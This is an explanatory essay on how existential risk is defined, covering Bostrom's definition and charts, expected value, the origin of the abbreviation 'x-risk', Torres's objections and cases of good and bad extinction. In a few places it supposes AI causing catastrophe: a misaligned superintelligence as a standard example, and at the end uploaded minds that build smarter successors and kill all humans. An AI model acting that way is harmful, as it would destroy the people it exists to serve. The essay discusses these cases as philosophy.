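# What "x-risk" means: severity, scope and unpredictability in the definition of existential risk

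## What is an existential risk, and what is the dispute about its definition?

An existential risk, or x-risk, is a danger that could wipe humanity out or permanently ruin its prospects. Standard examples are a collision with a large asteroid, all-out nuclear war, an engineered virus, and a very capable artificial intelligence with badly chosen goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in a 2002 paper, and a small academic field has since grown up around it, with its own research centres and conferences. One of the field's disputes is about what the term means.

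### Bostrom's definition

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) calls a risk existential if its bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

"Earth-originating intelligent life" covers more than the human species. If our descendants evolved until no biologist would class them as *Homo sapiens*, our species would be gone, but nothing terrible need have happened. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves discusses this case and some related ones in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). It would also not be an existential catastrophe if the Earth became uninhabitable but people were living equally good lives on other planets, since physical location has no moral importance of its own. But a flourishing alien civilisation elsewhere would not make up for the loss of intelligent life that originated on Earth.

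The meaning of "annihilate" is clear, with one qualification. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down. Bostrom did not want to count such an ending, after humanity had realised much of its potential, and he made this explicit in a later version of the definition by writing "premature extinction".

"Permanently" excludes disasters from which humanity recovers, so a world war fought with conventional weapons is not an existential catastrophe, and neither is a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade, though Bostrom calls both extremely horrible. "Drastically" excludes small losses, even lasting ones, but doesn't specify how large a loss must be.

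The remaining word, "potential", is the hardest. It roughly means what humanity could still achieve. Bostrom describes a few ways humanity could lose it without dying out. Civilisation might collapse and never recover, perhaps because earlier generations had used up the easily reached coal, oil and ores. Or a world government might make itself safe from revolt and stop all further progress. Bostrom also had a particular future in mind, a "posthuman" society of people with far greater powers and far longer lives, and concluded that never developing the technology for it would itself be an existential disaster. One can accept the definition without sharing that picture of the future.

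The definition does not mention how likely the bad outcome is, or how easily anyone could see it coming.

### Four distinctions

Writers often use "existential risk" to mean both the chance of a catastrophe and the catastrophe itself. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, the Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) define an existential risk as a chance of a terrible event and an existential catastrophe as the event itself. On these definitions, "a 1% existential risk" means a 1% chance of catastrophe, while "a 1% chance of an existential risk" strictly means a 1% chance that a risk of catastrophe will arise.

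Before the first test of an atomic bomb, there was some concern that the explosion would set off a chain reaction and ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this could not have happened. Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because the outcome had some probability given what was known at the time, and people have to decide on the knowledge they have. On this view, there can be a real risk of a catastrophe that is in fact impossible. He treats nuclear war similarly. For it to count as an existential risk, it is enough that we can't be sure it wouldn't cause an existential catastrophe.

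Extinction is also narrower than existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and watches everyone so closely that rebellion is hopeless. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last people die. If only extinction counted, the eruption would be the existential catastrophe. But the worst of the damage came with the regime, so Cotton-Barratt and Ord want a definition that counts the regime as the catastrophe.

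Greaves adds cases that involve no extinction. After a nuclear war or a pandemic, a small population might survive at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation might never return. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support without hastening extinction. Greaves grants that "existential" is an odd word for disasters in which people go on existing. She keeps it for continuity with earlier work, and notes that one could reply that the existence of a flourishing future is at stake.

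The terms "existential risk" and "extinction risk" are used inconsistently. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, gives the wide definition but uses the two terms interchangeably because his review is only about what could kill everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) keeps "extinction risk" for the biological end of the species and lists irreversible collapse and permanent human disempowerment as separate endpoints, on the ground that mortality alone can't measure how grave such an outcome is. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever that is what one means, because everyone understands it and "existential risk" is jargon.

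The term "global catastrophic risk" is looser still. It covers threats of serious harm to human well-being worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, illustrated the severity required on its web page *Global Catastrophic Risks*. An earthquake with 10,000 deaths would not qualify and an influenza pandemic with 10 million deaths would, but the page sets no threshold between the two figures. Existential risks are usually treated as the extreme end of this class. According to *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* (Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), the key difference is that an existential catastrophe curtails the possibility of recovery.

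The number of dead is therefore a poor guide to whether a catastrophe is existential. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1 and 5% of the world's population, and the world recovered. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not be existential, since it would not permanently destroy humanity's potential. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2022 estimate that such a war could kill over 2 billion people, largely because smoke in the upper atmosphere would dim the sun and cause crops to fail. Another team of modellers expects less soot and a milder outcome. Even if 2 billion people died, the war would not be existential in Bostrom's sense so long as the survivors could rebuild. A permanent world dictatorship might be existential even if it killed far fewer people.

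The last distinction, between an improbable danger and an unpredictable one, matters most for the dispute over the definition. The idea of expected value makes the distinction easier to see.

### Expected value, and what it needs

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. It equals the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

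Suppose a weak dam has a 1 in 10 chance of bursting this year and would kill 5,000 people if it did. The expected loss is a tenth of 5,000, or 500 lives. A second danger has only a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of striking this year, but it would kill all 8 billion people alive. The expected loss is a millionth of 8 billion, or 8,000 lives. By this measure the second danger is sixteen times as bad, although it will almost certainly not happen this year.

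The sum so far includes only people now living. If future generations count as well, the loss grows by a further factor. Bostrom points out that the size of this factor depends on whether, and how steeply, one discounts benefits in the far future. This reasoning underlies much of the concern with existential risk. Greaves writes that, with so much at stake, even a tiny reduction in the probability of catastrophe could plausibly score very highly. In 2002, Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, but he added that the subject would deserve very serious attention even at about 1%.

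The arithmetic needs a probability to work on, though, and for some dangers nobody has one worth trusting.

The probability of a large asteroid hitting Earth is low and fairly well known. In 2002 Bostrom put the rate of impacts by bodies at least a kilometre across at about one every half a million years, or roughly 1 in 5,000 per century. Astronomers have since plotted the paths of 95% of the asteroids above that size. ÓhÉigeartaigh, drawing on Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, now puts the chance of such an impact in the coming century at 1 in 120,000. How much harm it would do is less certain, but people can measure the chance of a collision and improve the estimate.

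Informed people can't agree even roughly on how likely an engineered disease is to wipe out humanity, and they have no series of past cases to settle the matter. Two researchers whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites judged the likelihood "extremely low" without ruling it out, while Ord put it as high as 1 in 30 for the coming century. ÓhÉigeartaigh comments that robust likelihoods are not possible here. The difficulty is this uncertainty about the probability, which may not be small.

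Bostrom also allowed for dangers nobody has thought of. He sorted his scenarios into four lists and included "something unforeseen" in each. In the list of sudden extinctions, which he arranged roughly by how probable he thought them, the unforeseen comes seventh of eleven, ahead of natural disease and asteroid impact. He said he meant the ranking as a basis for discussion. Asteroid impact is well understood but still on the list, so a risk can be existential without being unpredictable.

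### The question in dispute

Bostrom's paper opens with three dimensions of risk. Scope is the size of the group at risk. Intensity, which later writers mostly call severity, is how badly each member of the group would suffer. Probability is the best current estimate of the chance of the bad outcome. Bostrom then charts risks by scope and intensity, marks the worst box with an X, and calls the risks in that box existential. These risks are global in scope and "terminal" in intensity, meaning their victims die or suffer irreversible ruin.

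Bostrom's paper therefore characterises existential risk in two ways, as Torres (2015) observed in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*. The chart sorts dangers by how many people they affect and how severely, while the sentence about annihilation and potential concerns what becomes of the future. Bostrom presents the two as equivalent, and they do agree about an asteroid that kills everyone, but it is less obvious that they always must. Some philosophers have since built on the sentence rather than the chart, defining an existential catastrophe by how much of the future's expected value it destroys. Others have kept the chart. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, sorts risks by scope and severity in a later and finer version of Bostrom's scheme.

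The three dimensions include probability but not unpredictability. In Bostrom's sense, a probability is only a best estimate, which one can make even about something one hardly understands. Two dangers can both have an estimated probability of 1%, even if one estimate is based on a century of measurements and the other on a guess.

Yet people who describe the field often stress how hard these dangers are to foresee. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh introduce existential and global catastrophic risks as very rare or unprecedented developments that offer little data and little chance to learn. They add that researchers lack good probabilities for the risks they have identified and are also unsure what the nature of the risks might be. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes of "deep uncertainty". The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023) lists ten characteristics that such hazards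 and their drivers share, giving "uncertainty and complexity" the same standing as global geographical scope and severe, cascading impacts.

Bostrom also emphasizes unpredictability, though he doesn't include it in his definition. He argues that trial and error won't work against existential risks because nobody gets a second try, so humanity has to anticipate new kinds of threat before they have ever done harm. One of his reasons for giving existential risks their own category is that their probability is hard to assess.

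He may have been right to leave unpredictability out. A trait can be typical of a category without defining it. Most people with influenza run a fever, for example, but the virus makes it influenza. Unpredictability might likewise be common among existential risks without being present in all of them. Or it might be more central, if existential risks differ from ordinary dangers because our usual ways of learning about danger fail. Scope and severity need the same scrutiny, since a category can be charted neatly and still have its boundary in the wrong place.

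The choice of definition matters because it determines which dangers people count, compare and pay to prevent. Attention is scarce and mitigation costly, as the Future of Humanity Institute put it, so people have to compare risks. When the US Congress ordered an official assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks in 2022, it defined existential risk only in terms of human extinction, according to the newsletter The Honest Broker (2024). Under that definition, a permanent world dictatorship would not be an existential catastrophe.

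## Where does the "X" in "x-risk" come from?

"X-risk" is short for "existential risk", but nobody seems to have recorded who first shortened it, or why they chose X for a word that begins with E. The most likely explanation is that "ex-" sounds like the name of the letter. Bostrom's 2002 chart, which has an X in the box for existential risks, may also have helped. The origin has some bearing on the dispute over the definition, because X stands for the unknown in a few other phrases about danger. If it did so here, that would hint that people first thought of existential risks as the unpredictable ones, but there is no good evidence that they did.

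### From the chart to the abbreviation

The full term, "existential risk", is slightly older than the 2002 paper. In May 2001 Bostrom, then at Yale, told a mailing list that he had a presentable version of a talk called "Existential Risks" and would soon give it again in Berlin.

In the published paper, Bostrom says that he will discuss "the sixth category, the one marked with an X", and only afterwards calls the risks in it existential risks. He doesn't explain the X. It might abbreviate the name he was about to introduce, or it might just be an ordinary mark on a chart to show readers where to look.

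In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom redrew the chart with more rows and columns and again marked the existential area with an unexplained "X". Elsewhere in the paper he uses the letter as an ordinary placeholder, writing of "some catastrophe X" whose probability a scientist has tried to estimate, so he evidently didn't reserve it for existential risk.

The earliest citation for the abbreviation in Word Spy's *x-risk*, an entry in an online dictionary of new words, is a headline of 8 September 2007 from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank. *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007) reproduces a talk that Bostrom gave at the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. Bostrom never says "x-risk" in the transcript. When he comes to existential risks on his slide, he calls their place on the chart "this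 top box here" and doesn't mention a letter.

He gives the talk's title as "Existential Risks and Artificial Intelligence". The headline shortens that title's "existential risks" to "X-Risk" and "artificial intelligence" to "AI", which suggests that the headline writer simply wanted something brief.

Headline writers normally avoid abbreviations that readers can't work out, so some readers may already have known this one. But other writers on the subject at the time spelled the term out even where space was short. *Two draft papers* (Yudkowsky, 2006), an email that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sent to several futurist mailing lists, has "AI and existential risk" in its subject line, which abbreviates only the first term. *State of Existential Risk in 2007* (2007), a blog post from January of that year, uses the full term in both its title and its text.

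The headline shows that the abbreviation existed by September 2007, but it could be much older. These messages are a handful out of many thousands, so they can't rule out an earlier use, and people may have said "x-risk" aloud for years before anyone typed it.

### What the letter could stand for

The simplest reading is that the X represents the sound at the start of "existential", much as "XL" represents "extra large". Wiktionary defines *x-risk* as "Initialism of existential risk", which correctly identifies the words being abbreviated, although an initialism uses first letters and this one would have to begin with E. The 2007 headline fits this reading well, and the reading doesn't require any assumptions about who had read what.

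The chart is a plausible source because it marks existential risks with an X, in the paper that defined the term, and appeared five years before the headline. But the evidence doesn't include anyone saying they took the abbreviation from it. The two readings are compatible. Bostrom may have chosen an X because of how "existential" sounds, and his readers may have found "x-risk" natural partly because they remembered the chart.

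"X-risk" probably began as "existential risk", and some people later heard "extinction" in it because that word has the same sound. Word Spy defines an x-risk as "A danger that could lead to human extinction". But it is doubtful that the "X" originally stood for "extinction", because the headline was about a talk in which Bostrom told his audience that extinction was only the most obvious kind of existential risk, and described others in which people survive.

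The remaining candidates, "extreme" and "unknown", are both guesses about the "x" in x-risk. "Unknown" is the more interesting guess because of what it would imply about the definition. It has a little support from the way people in the field talk. For example, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that many existential risks may be "unknown unknowns" and that some of the biggest may still be undiscovered, but this warning has no connection with the letter "x".

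The guess that the X means "unknown" also fits the chart badly, because Bostrom's X applies to everything in the box, including dangers that scientists understand. Asteroids are in the box, for example, and in the 2006 talk he described asteroid and comet impacts as a risk that is "real but knowably small" and that people can rigorously calculate.

### "X factors" and "X-events"

Some writers on risk have used "X" to mean the unknown or the extreme, and readers can easily assume that their terms are related to "x-risk".

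The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2013* report (2013) includes a chapter, developed with the journal *Nature*, on "X factors". The chapter defines them as "emerging concerns of possible future importance and with unknown consequences", so the "X" here clearly stands for the unknown. In *X Factors* (World Economic Forum, 2013), an article about the chapter, the *Nature* editor Tim Appenzeller calls these dangers "unpredictable by nature". *Davos* (DiChristina, 2013), a blog post subtitled "X Marks the Unknown", describes a session at the Forum's annual meeting titled "X Factors: Preparing for the Unknown".

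The chapter has five examples:

- runaway climate change
- significant cognitive enhancement, through drugs or brain implants
- a rogue state or rich individual altering the climate without permission
- the costs of living longer
- the discovery of alien life

The Future of Humanity Institute also lists climate change and the unwise use of human enhancement as possible existential risks, but *Nature*'s editors chose their X factors by a different test. The section on longer lives is mostly about money, such as the £23 billion a year that Britain spends on caring for people with dementia, nearly as much as it spends on stroke, heart disease and cancer together. The main short-term effect of finding alien life, according to the chapter, would be more funding for science. An X factor needn't even be bad, since the chapter describes these issues as possible opportunities too.

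Any link to Bostrom is weak and rests only on a shared institution, the Oxford Martin School. Neither the chapter nor its reference list mentions him or existential risk. Wharton's *World Seen as More at Risk from Markets and Mother Nature* (2013), a press release from one of the report's partners, names the school as a contributor to the report. Bostrom gave the school as one of his affiliations in his 2013 paper.

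"X-event" comes from the mathematician John Casti, and its X stands for "extreme". The Kirkus review of his 2012 book *X-Events* gives the phrase as "extreme event—X-event, for short". *Extreme Events*, a Finnish report by Casti, Ilmola and colleagues from a project that began in late 2009, also uses the spelling "Xevent".

Casti explained the idea at a workshop summarised in the National Research Council's *Can Earth's and Society's Systems Meet the Needs of 10 Billion People?* (2014). He said that trends usually continue, so predicting more of the same is usually right. On rare occasions a trend turns, and some of these turning points are X-events, which have a low probability and a high impact. The sharper the turn, the greater the event's "X factor", a phrase he and the Forum use differently. Nobody can predict what sets off an X-event. His examples of triggers include the collapse of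 the bank Lehman Brothers and the self-immolation of a Tunisian fruit seller, which began the Arab Spring. He thinks one can still study the conditions that make a society vulnerable.

So surprise is part of Casti's idea, as it is of the Forum's. But X-events differ from existential catastrophes because people usually recover from them. Casti told the workshop that the survivors are more resilient, that X-events clear away institutions that have outlived their use, and that human progress requires them. He gave the Fukushima nuclear accident as an example, because it led the Japanese to question the close ties between government and industry. He could not have said this of an existential catastrophe, since Bostrom's definition excludes anything from which humanity recovers. Casti's list does include the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, which made room for us but was much closer to an existential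 catastrophe for them.

Casti said that trends end with either a "bang" or a "whimper", and Bostrom had used "bangs" and "whimpers" to name two of his four classes of existential risk. The shared words don't show that Casti borrowed from Bostrom, because Bostrom credits them to T. S. Eliot's poem *The Hollow Men*, which Casti could also have known.

The dates also make it unlikely that either phrase was the source of "x-risk". Casti's project began two years after the IEET headline, and the Forum's chapter came out more than five years after it. "X-risk" may have influenced the other two phrases, but nobody has produced evidence that it did. X is a popular letter for anything dramatic or mysterious, so people could easily have picked it independently.

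### Which risks does the abbreviation cover?

Dictionaries give "x-risk" two different meanings. Word Spy defines it as a danger of human extinction, while Wiktionary lists it as short for existential risk, which Bostrom defines more broadly. Both quote *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?*, a 2012 post by the writer Luke Muehlhauser. In the passage on Word Spy, Muehlhauser moves from "the risk of human extinction" to "x-risk" as if they were much the same. In the one on Wiktionary, he switches between "x-risk" and "existential risk". The historian Thomas Moynihan later used *X-Risk* as the title of a book about how people came to think about human extinction, according to the publisher's description from Penguin Random House.

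Guthmann (2022) proposed a separate abbreviation for extinction risk in *We Should Give Extinction Risk an Acronym*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that people sometimes say "x-risk" when they mean extinction risk because they want something short. He suggested "e-risk", "d-risk" (for death or disappearance) or "a-risk" (for annihilation), and admitted that "e-risk" might confuse people because "existential" also starts with an E.

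The comments illustrated his point. Greg Colbourn replied that "x-risk" should "remain" the term for extinction risk, with "doom" for the wider category. He then corrected himself, saying he had fallen for "the original confusion", since the X had always stood for "existential". He now proposed keeping "x-risk" for extinction risk and using "ex-risk" for existential risk. Guthmann liked this, noting that "extinction" has the "phonetic x" too, but he denied that "x-risk" already meant extinction risk. The distinction would work only in writing, since the two terms sound identical.

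Guthmann and Colbourn also disagreed about where the categories overlap. Guthmann thought a disaster that kills everyone might be an extinction risk but not an existential one if the future would have been even worse had they lived. Colbourn said it was both. Bostrom's 2013 paper supports Colbourn, since it counts every premature extinction of humanity as an existential catastrophe, even one that some theories of value would rate as fairly harmless.

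Other commenters didn't want any new abbreviation. Matt Sharp thought that acronyms too often make things needlessly hard to understand. Gordon Worley argued that existential risk already includes extinction risk, and that singling extinction risk out would mostly be an attempt to make it seem more important.

In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Michael Aird gives simpler advice, which is to say "extinction" when you mean extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had recommended the same, and Aird adds links to a podcast and two posts that use "existential" when discussing only extinction. He also wants people to stop using "existential risk" for the catastrophe itself, and gives an example of the confusion this causes. Two researchers assumed in a model that each pandemic arising from a certain kind of research had a one in ten thousand chance "of causing an existential risk".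 Other researchers who reviewed the estimate couldn't tell whether it meant extinction itself or only some danger of it, though they found the second reading implausible, since any global pandemic surely creates some danger.

Spelling the term out doesn't remove the confusion, because people also disagree about the plain meaning of "existential". Some complain that the word has no precise sense in ordinary English and would rather name the outcome they are worried about. An ordinary reader might well count the collapse of society as an existential risk but not a future in which humanity never gets beyond the solar system, though Bostrom's definition could cover that too. Others find the word clear and take an existential risk to be a risk to existence, which is a natural reading but brings the term back to meaning extinction.

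Aird's advice is sensible, although even "extinction" can mislead. When Worley objected to giving extinction risk its own acronym, he was thinking partly of climate change, which might wipe out a large share of species without ending all life. Guthmann had meant the end of humanity. "Human extinction" is only one word longer and would have prevented the misunderstanding.

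## Do scope and severity mark out the category?

Scope and severity together pick out roughly the right dangers, but neither does so alone. The most important factor is one part of scope, the number of future generations that a disaster affects. Bostrom's 2002 chart had no row for future generations. He added one in 2008 and another in 2013, and also changed the columns.

### Three versions of the chart

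| Version | Scope, from narrow to wide | Severity, from mild to grave | Existential risks are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | personal, local, global | endurable, terminal | global and terminal |
| 2008 | personal, local, global, trans-generational | imperceptible, endurable, terminal | trans-generational and terminal |
| 2013 | personal, local, global, trans-generational, pan-generational | imperceptible, endurable, crushing | pan-generational and crushing |

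In the first version, Bostrom gave a stolen car as an example of a personal, endurable risk and death as a personal, terminal one. He classed a recession in one country as local and endurable, genocide as local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer as global and endurable.

The second version appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. They added a "trans-generational" row for risks that would affect every generation that could come to exist, and an "imperceptible" column for harms that people barely notice, such as losing one hair. They moved existential risks up to the new top row. Global catastrophic risks filled the four boxes with at least global scope and at least endurable intensity. They classed the 1918 influenza, for example, as global and endurable.

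In 2013 Bostrom redefined "trans-generational" to mean affecting humanity for numerous generations. He added a "pan-generational" row above it for risks that affect all or almost all future generations. A five-century dark age would therefore be trans-generational in the 2013 sense but not the 2008 sense. He also renamed intensity "severity" and its worst level "crushing", which he defined as "causing death or a permanent and drastic reduction of quality of life".

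In the first chart, permanence was implicitly part of severity, because a disaster was endurable only if people could recover from it or find ways of coping. The later charts give duration its own rows, but the definition of the worst column still includes "permanent", which caused problems later.

### Why the category needs both

Severity alone doesn't make an event an existential catastrophe. A fatal car crash is severe for its victims, but it doesn't threaten humanity. Nothing worse can happen to a people than annihilation by genocide, which Bostrom notes was the fate of several American Indian nations, but the rest of humanity survives it. Scope isn't enough either. Warming by a thousandth of a degree would affect everyone on Earth, but no one would notice. The loss of one species of beetle, an example from the 2013 chart, would last forever, but few people would notice.

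Ageing is a harder case because it is both global and deadly. It looks like an existential risk under the 2002 definitions, but the species survives it because people have children before they die of it. In 2008 Bostrom and Ćirković put "Ageing?" in the global, terminal box and moved existential risks to the row above.

The new row doesn't obviously solve the problem. Ageing will kill people in every future generation unless somebody finds a cure, so by the letter of the definition it is trans-generational too. To exclude it, one has to distinguish between killing every member of a group and ending the group, since a population continues even though ageing kills each individual in it. Bostrom's wording moved towards this distinction. In 2002 he defined intensity as how badly a risk would affect "each individual in the group", and in 2013 he defined severity as how badly it would affect "this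 population".

The opposite case also supports the second wording. Bostrom mentions a future in which people commit collective suicide or, as the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement hopes, stop reproducing. If everyone stopped having children, nobody would have to die early or live badly, but humanity would end within about a century. A measure of harm to each living person would not capture this.

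### What probability does

Bostrom uses a third dimension, probability, to rank risks within the chart. A one-in-a-billion chance that everyone dies belongs in the same box as a one-in-ten chance, but the second is far more serious. He therefore says that risks become more serious towards the top right of the chart only if their probabilities are equal. In 2002 he added that a risk matters more if our actions can make it much more or less likely.

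A hazard that could turn out in several ways is harder to place. A pandemic might end as the one in 1918 did, or it might kill everyone. Bostrom's rule was that nuclear war counts as existential if we can't be sure it wouldn't be. Taken strictly, this rule would include almost any large war or epidemic, since each has some tiny chance of leading to ruin.

In practice, Bostrom used probability to keep his 2002 list of sudden extinctions short. He left off supervolcanoes, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts and air pollution because they seemed too unlikely to cause a global, terminal disaster. But he was deciding which risks deserved discussion, and a supervolcano that killed everyone would still be an existential catastrophe, however improbable it had been.

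### A war that kills 99% and a war that kills everyone

The best-known argument for giving so much weight to future generations comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes in the 2013 paper. Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would say the opposite.

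Parfit thought the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because he counted the people who could live later. If we count only deaths, he was wrong, since out of 8 billion people the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second only another 80 million. But the Earth will stay habitable for at least a billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If all of that possible history were a single day, less than a second would have passed, and survivors of the first war might still have the rest.

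Bostrom estimated how many people could live in the future. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, there could be 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ years of human life. That is enough for 10¹⁶ lives of about a hundred years each, more than a million times the present population.

The loss from the 99% war is much smaller if the survivors recover. It consists of the 7.92 billion dead and the people who would otherwise have been born during the recovery. On Bostrom's assumptions, a century-long recovery would add at most a billion lives, so the total would be little more than the death toll. Even if recovery took 10,000 years and hardly anyone lived in the meantime, the loss would be about 100 billion lives, or a hundred-thousandth of the loss from extinction.

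The 10¹⁶ figure is Bostrom's most conservative. If people settle other planets, he estimates at least 10³⁴ years of human life, which makes the gap between the two wars far wider.

But the comparison depends on three assumptions:

- Future lives count as much as present ones, even though the people in question may never exist. Bostrom adopts this as a simplification. For someone who rejects it, the second war may be worse mainly because of the extra 80 million deaths.
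- Humanity would otherwise have lasted a very long time. If something else were going to end it in a thousand years, extinction now would cost only about 10 billion future lives, and the two differences that Parfit compared would be of similar size.
- The survivors recover. If they never rebuilt, the 99% war would be an existential catastrophe too.

If we grant all three, scope matters much more than severity. Moving from a global disaster to a pan-generational one multiplies the number of people affected by about a million. Moving from endurable to crushing severity makes less difference, because someone who loses a whole hundred-year life loses only a hundred times as much as someone who loses one year.

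The definition still needs severity to exclude small but endless harms. Suppose a new disease shortened every future life by one day. Over 10¹⁶ lives, that would add up to about 270 billion lifetimes, which is more than thirty times the number of people now alive and far more than the loss from the 99% war with a quick recovery. Yet each person would lose less than a thirty-thousandth of a lifetime, and nobody would call that an existential catastrophe. Bostrom agrees that small, persistent losses add up to a great deal, and thinks it might be worth temporarily lowering welfare to avoid them. But they fall outside the category because they are not crushing.

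### Crushing compared with what?

Bostrom would call it an existential catastrophe if technology stopped advancing for good, even if everyone from then on lived about as well as people do today. He counts permanent stagnation as one of four kinds of existential catastrophe, along with extinction, and says that all four involve "pan-generational crushing".

This makes sense only if severity is a comparison with how well people could have lived. That comparison is explicit in the 2008 definition, which refers to a drastic and permanent reduction in quality of life "compared to what would otherwise have been possible". But people don't normally judge severity this way. We don't say that someone with a comfortable life has suffered a crushing harm because a much better life was possible.

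If severity means harm in the ordinary sense, comfortable stagnation is not an existential catastrophe, which contradicts Bostrom's classification. If severity includes falling short of a better future, we have to know what humanity could have achieved before we can use the chart. Severity then depends on the idea of lost potential, so it can't replace it.

### Torres's objections

The philosopher Émile P. Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, thought the axes themselves needed revision and made four main objections to the 2008 chart in *A New Typology of Risks* (2015).

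One problem is that the rows mix space with time. "Personal", "local" and "global" describe how widely a harm spreads, while "trans-generational" also describes how long it lasts. This leaves no place for a harm that affects one person at first and then that person's descendants. Torres's example is a survivable mutation in the germline, the cells that pass genes on to children.

The objection is sound. Bostrom defines a local risk partly by geography, so his labels don't fit well with the possible reply that the rows simply count people, from one person to everyone who will ever live. But the flaw makes little difference to the top row, because an existential catastrophe affects everyone from then on, wherever they live.

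Torres also objects that "terminal" includes outcomes that people survive, such as a life sentence, which was one of Bostrom's examples in 2002. The word is confusing, and Bostrom had already replaced it with "crushing" in 2013. But renaming the column doesn't settle whether death and lasting ruin should share it. Torres wanted to separate them, using "terminal" only for death or extinction and "endurable" for everything else.

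The third complaint is that the definition counts permanence twice. A trans-generational risk is already permanent because it affects all future generations, and a terminal risk kills people or reduces their quality of life "permanently". Torres calls this tautological, though "redundant" would be more accurate.

For existential risks the repetition is real, but lower down the chart "permanent" has a different meaning. Bostrom uses the word for both individual lives and the future of humanity, though he needs a different kind of permanence for each. A life sentence is permanent for the prisoner, but it ends when the prisoner dies. A tyranny that lasted a century could ruin whole lives without harming anyone born after it fell.

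Finally, Torres argues that "imperceptible" is a mild kind of "endurable" and shouldn't have its own column. That is how the words work in ordinary English, but Bostrom defines an endurable risk as one that causes significant harm, so his two categories don't overlap. Either way, the same risks count as existential.

### A chart with three axes

Torres's solution is to assess any disaster separately by its spatial scope (how many people it affects at a given moment), its temporal scope (how many it affects over a stretch of time) and its intensity (how badly it affects them). In temporal scope, "generational" means lasting one or a few generations, and "transgenerational" means roughly permanent.

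| Example | Spatial scope | Temporal scope | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineered pandemic that kills everyone | global | transgenerational | terminal |
| A permanent, oppressive world government | global | transgenerational | endurable |
| Ageing | global | generational | terminal |
| The volcanic winter after the Toba eruption | global | generational | endurable |
| Superstorm Sandy in New York | local | generational | endurable |
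| A survivable germline mutation | personal | transgenerational | endurable |

The new chart has a place for the mutation and shows clearly how a pandemic that kills everyone differs from a permanent tyranny, but it handles ageing less well. Torres calls ageing generational because it kills individuals, not the population. Yet the mutation is transgenerational because parents pass it on to their children, and ageing recurs in every generation too. Over time, ageing affects everyone. Torres keeps it out of the worst category by asking about individuals in one case and the whole population in the other, much as Bostrom's change of wording did.

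Dropping "imperceptible" also has an awkward result. Torres counts any event with global scope as a global catastrophic risk. Taken literally, this would include warming by a thousandth of a degree, which Bostrom's "imperceptible" column kept out but which is now a very mild endurable event.

The larger problem is that existential risks no longer fit in one box. Torres first wanted to reserve the term for global, transgenerational, terminal risks, which would have excluded a permanent tyranny. In *A New Typology of Risks*, Torres changed position and included the worst endurable risks too, for two reasons. A permanent tyranny might prevent future lives worth living just as effectively as extinction would. And people can't recover from either disaster, so they can't learn from it to avoid the next one.

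Parfit's argument supports this change. If the war that kills everyone is so much worse because of the future it destroys, then a disaster that ruins the same future without killing anyone might be comparably bad. But answering Torres's three questions doesn't determine which endurable disasters are bad enough to count, so Torres still relies on Bostrom's test, a drastic loss of potential. The separate axes describe disasters more precisely but give the category a less tidy boundary.

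### Good and bad extinction

The chart also doesn't specify whose future is at stake. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, published two weeks earlier, Torres tested two definitions against imaginary futures. Bostrom's definition referred to Earth-originating intelligent life. The other equated existential risk with a threat to the human species, as the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk did at the time.

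In the first future, evolution gradually turns *Homo sapiens* into a wiser, healthier and more altruistic species. Torres calls this the problem of good extinction. It is a problem only for the species-based definition, because Bostrom's broad sense of "humanity" includes such descendants. Toby Ord similarly says that his focus on humanity isn't meant to exclude the value of "successors to Homo sapiens", as quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*.

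Torres wondered whether this wider definition might be too wide, and asked whether intelligent life would have survived if humans died out but chimpanzees didn't. Bostrom had already answered this in a 2013 footnote, taking "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture, which excludes chimpanzees. Greaves adds a moral reason for giving humans special attention, since they have a greater capacity for well-being than individuals of most other species, as well as greater intelligence. Another intelligent species might evolve later, but Bostrom thinks this is far from certain, and such a species might not have the qualities we value.

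Extinction might also be good if it were better for nobody to exist at all. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that in that case, collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster. By 2013 he had changed his mind and counted every premature extinction. The later rule is easier to apply, because people can agree that extinction is an existential catastrophe while disagreeing about how bad it would be.

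The second imaginary future is a harder case for Bostrom's definition. Scientists copy the mind of a religious extremist into a computer, where it runs much faster than a human brain and makes many copies of itself. The copies design still more intelligent successors, which share their beliefs. These beings kill all humans, then colonise space and live happily. On Bostrom's definition, no existential catastrophe has occurred, because Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and flourished. Torres calls this the problem of bad extinction.

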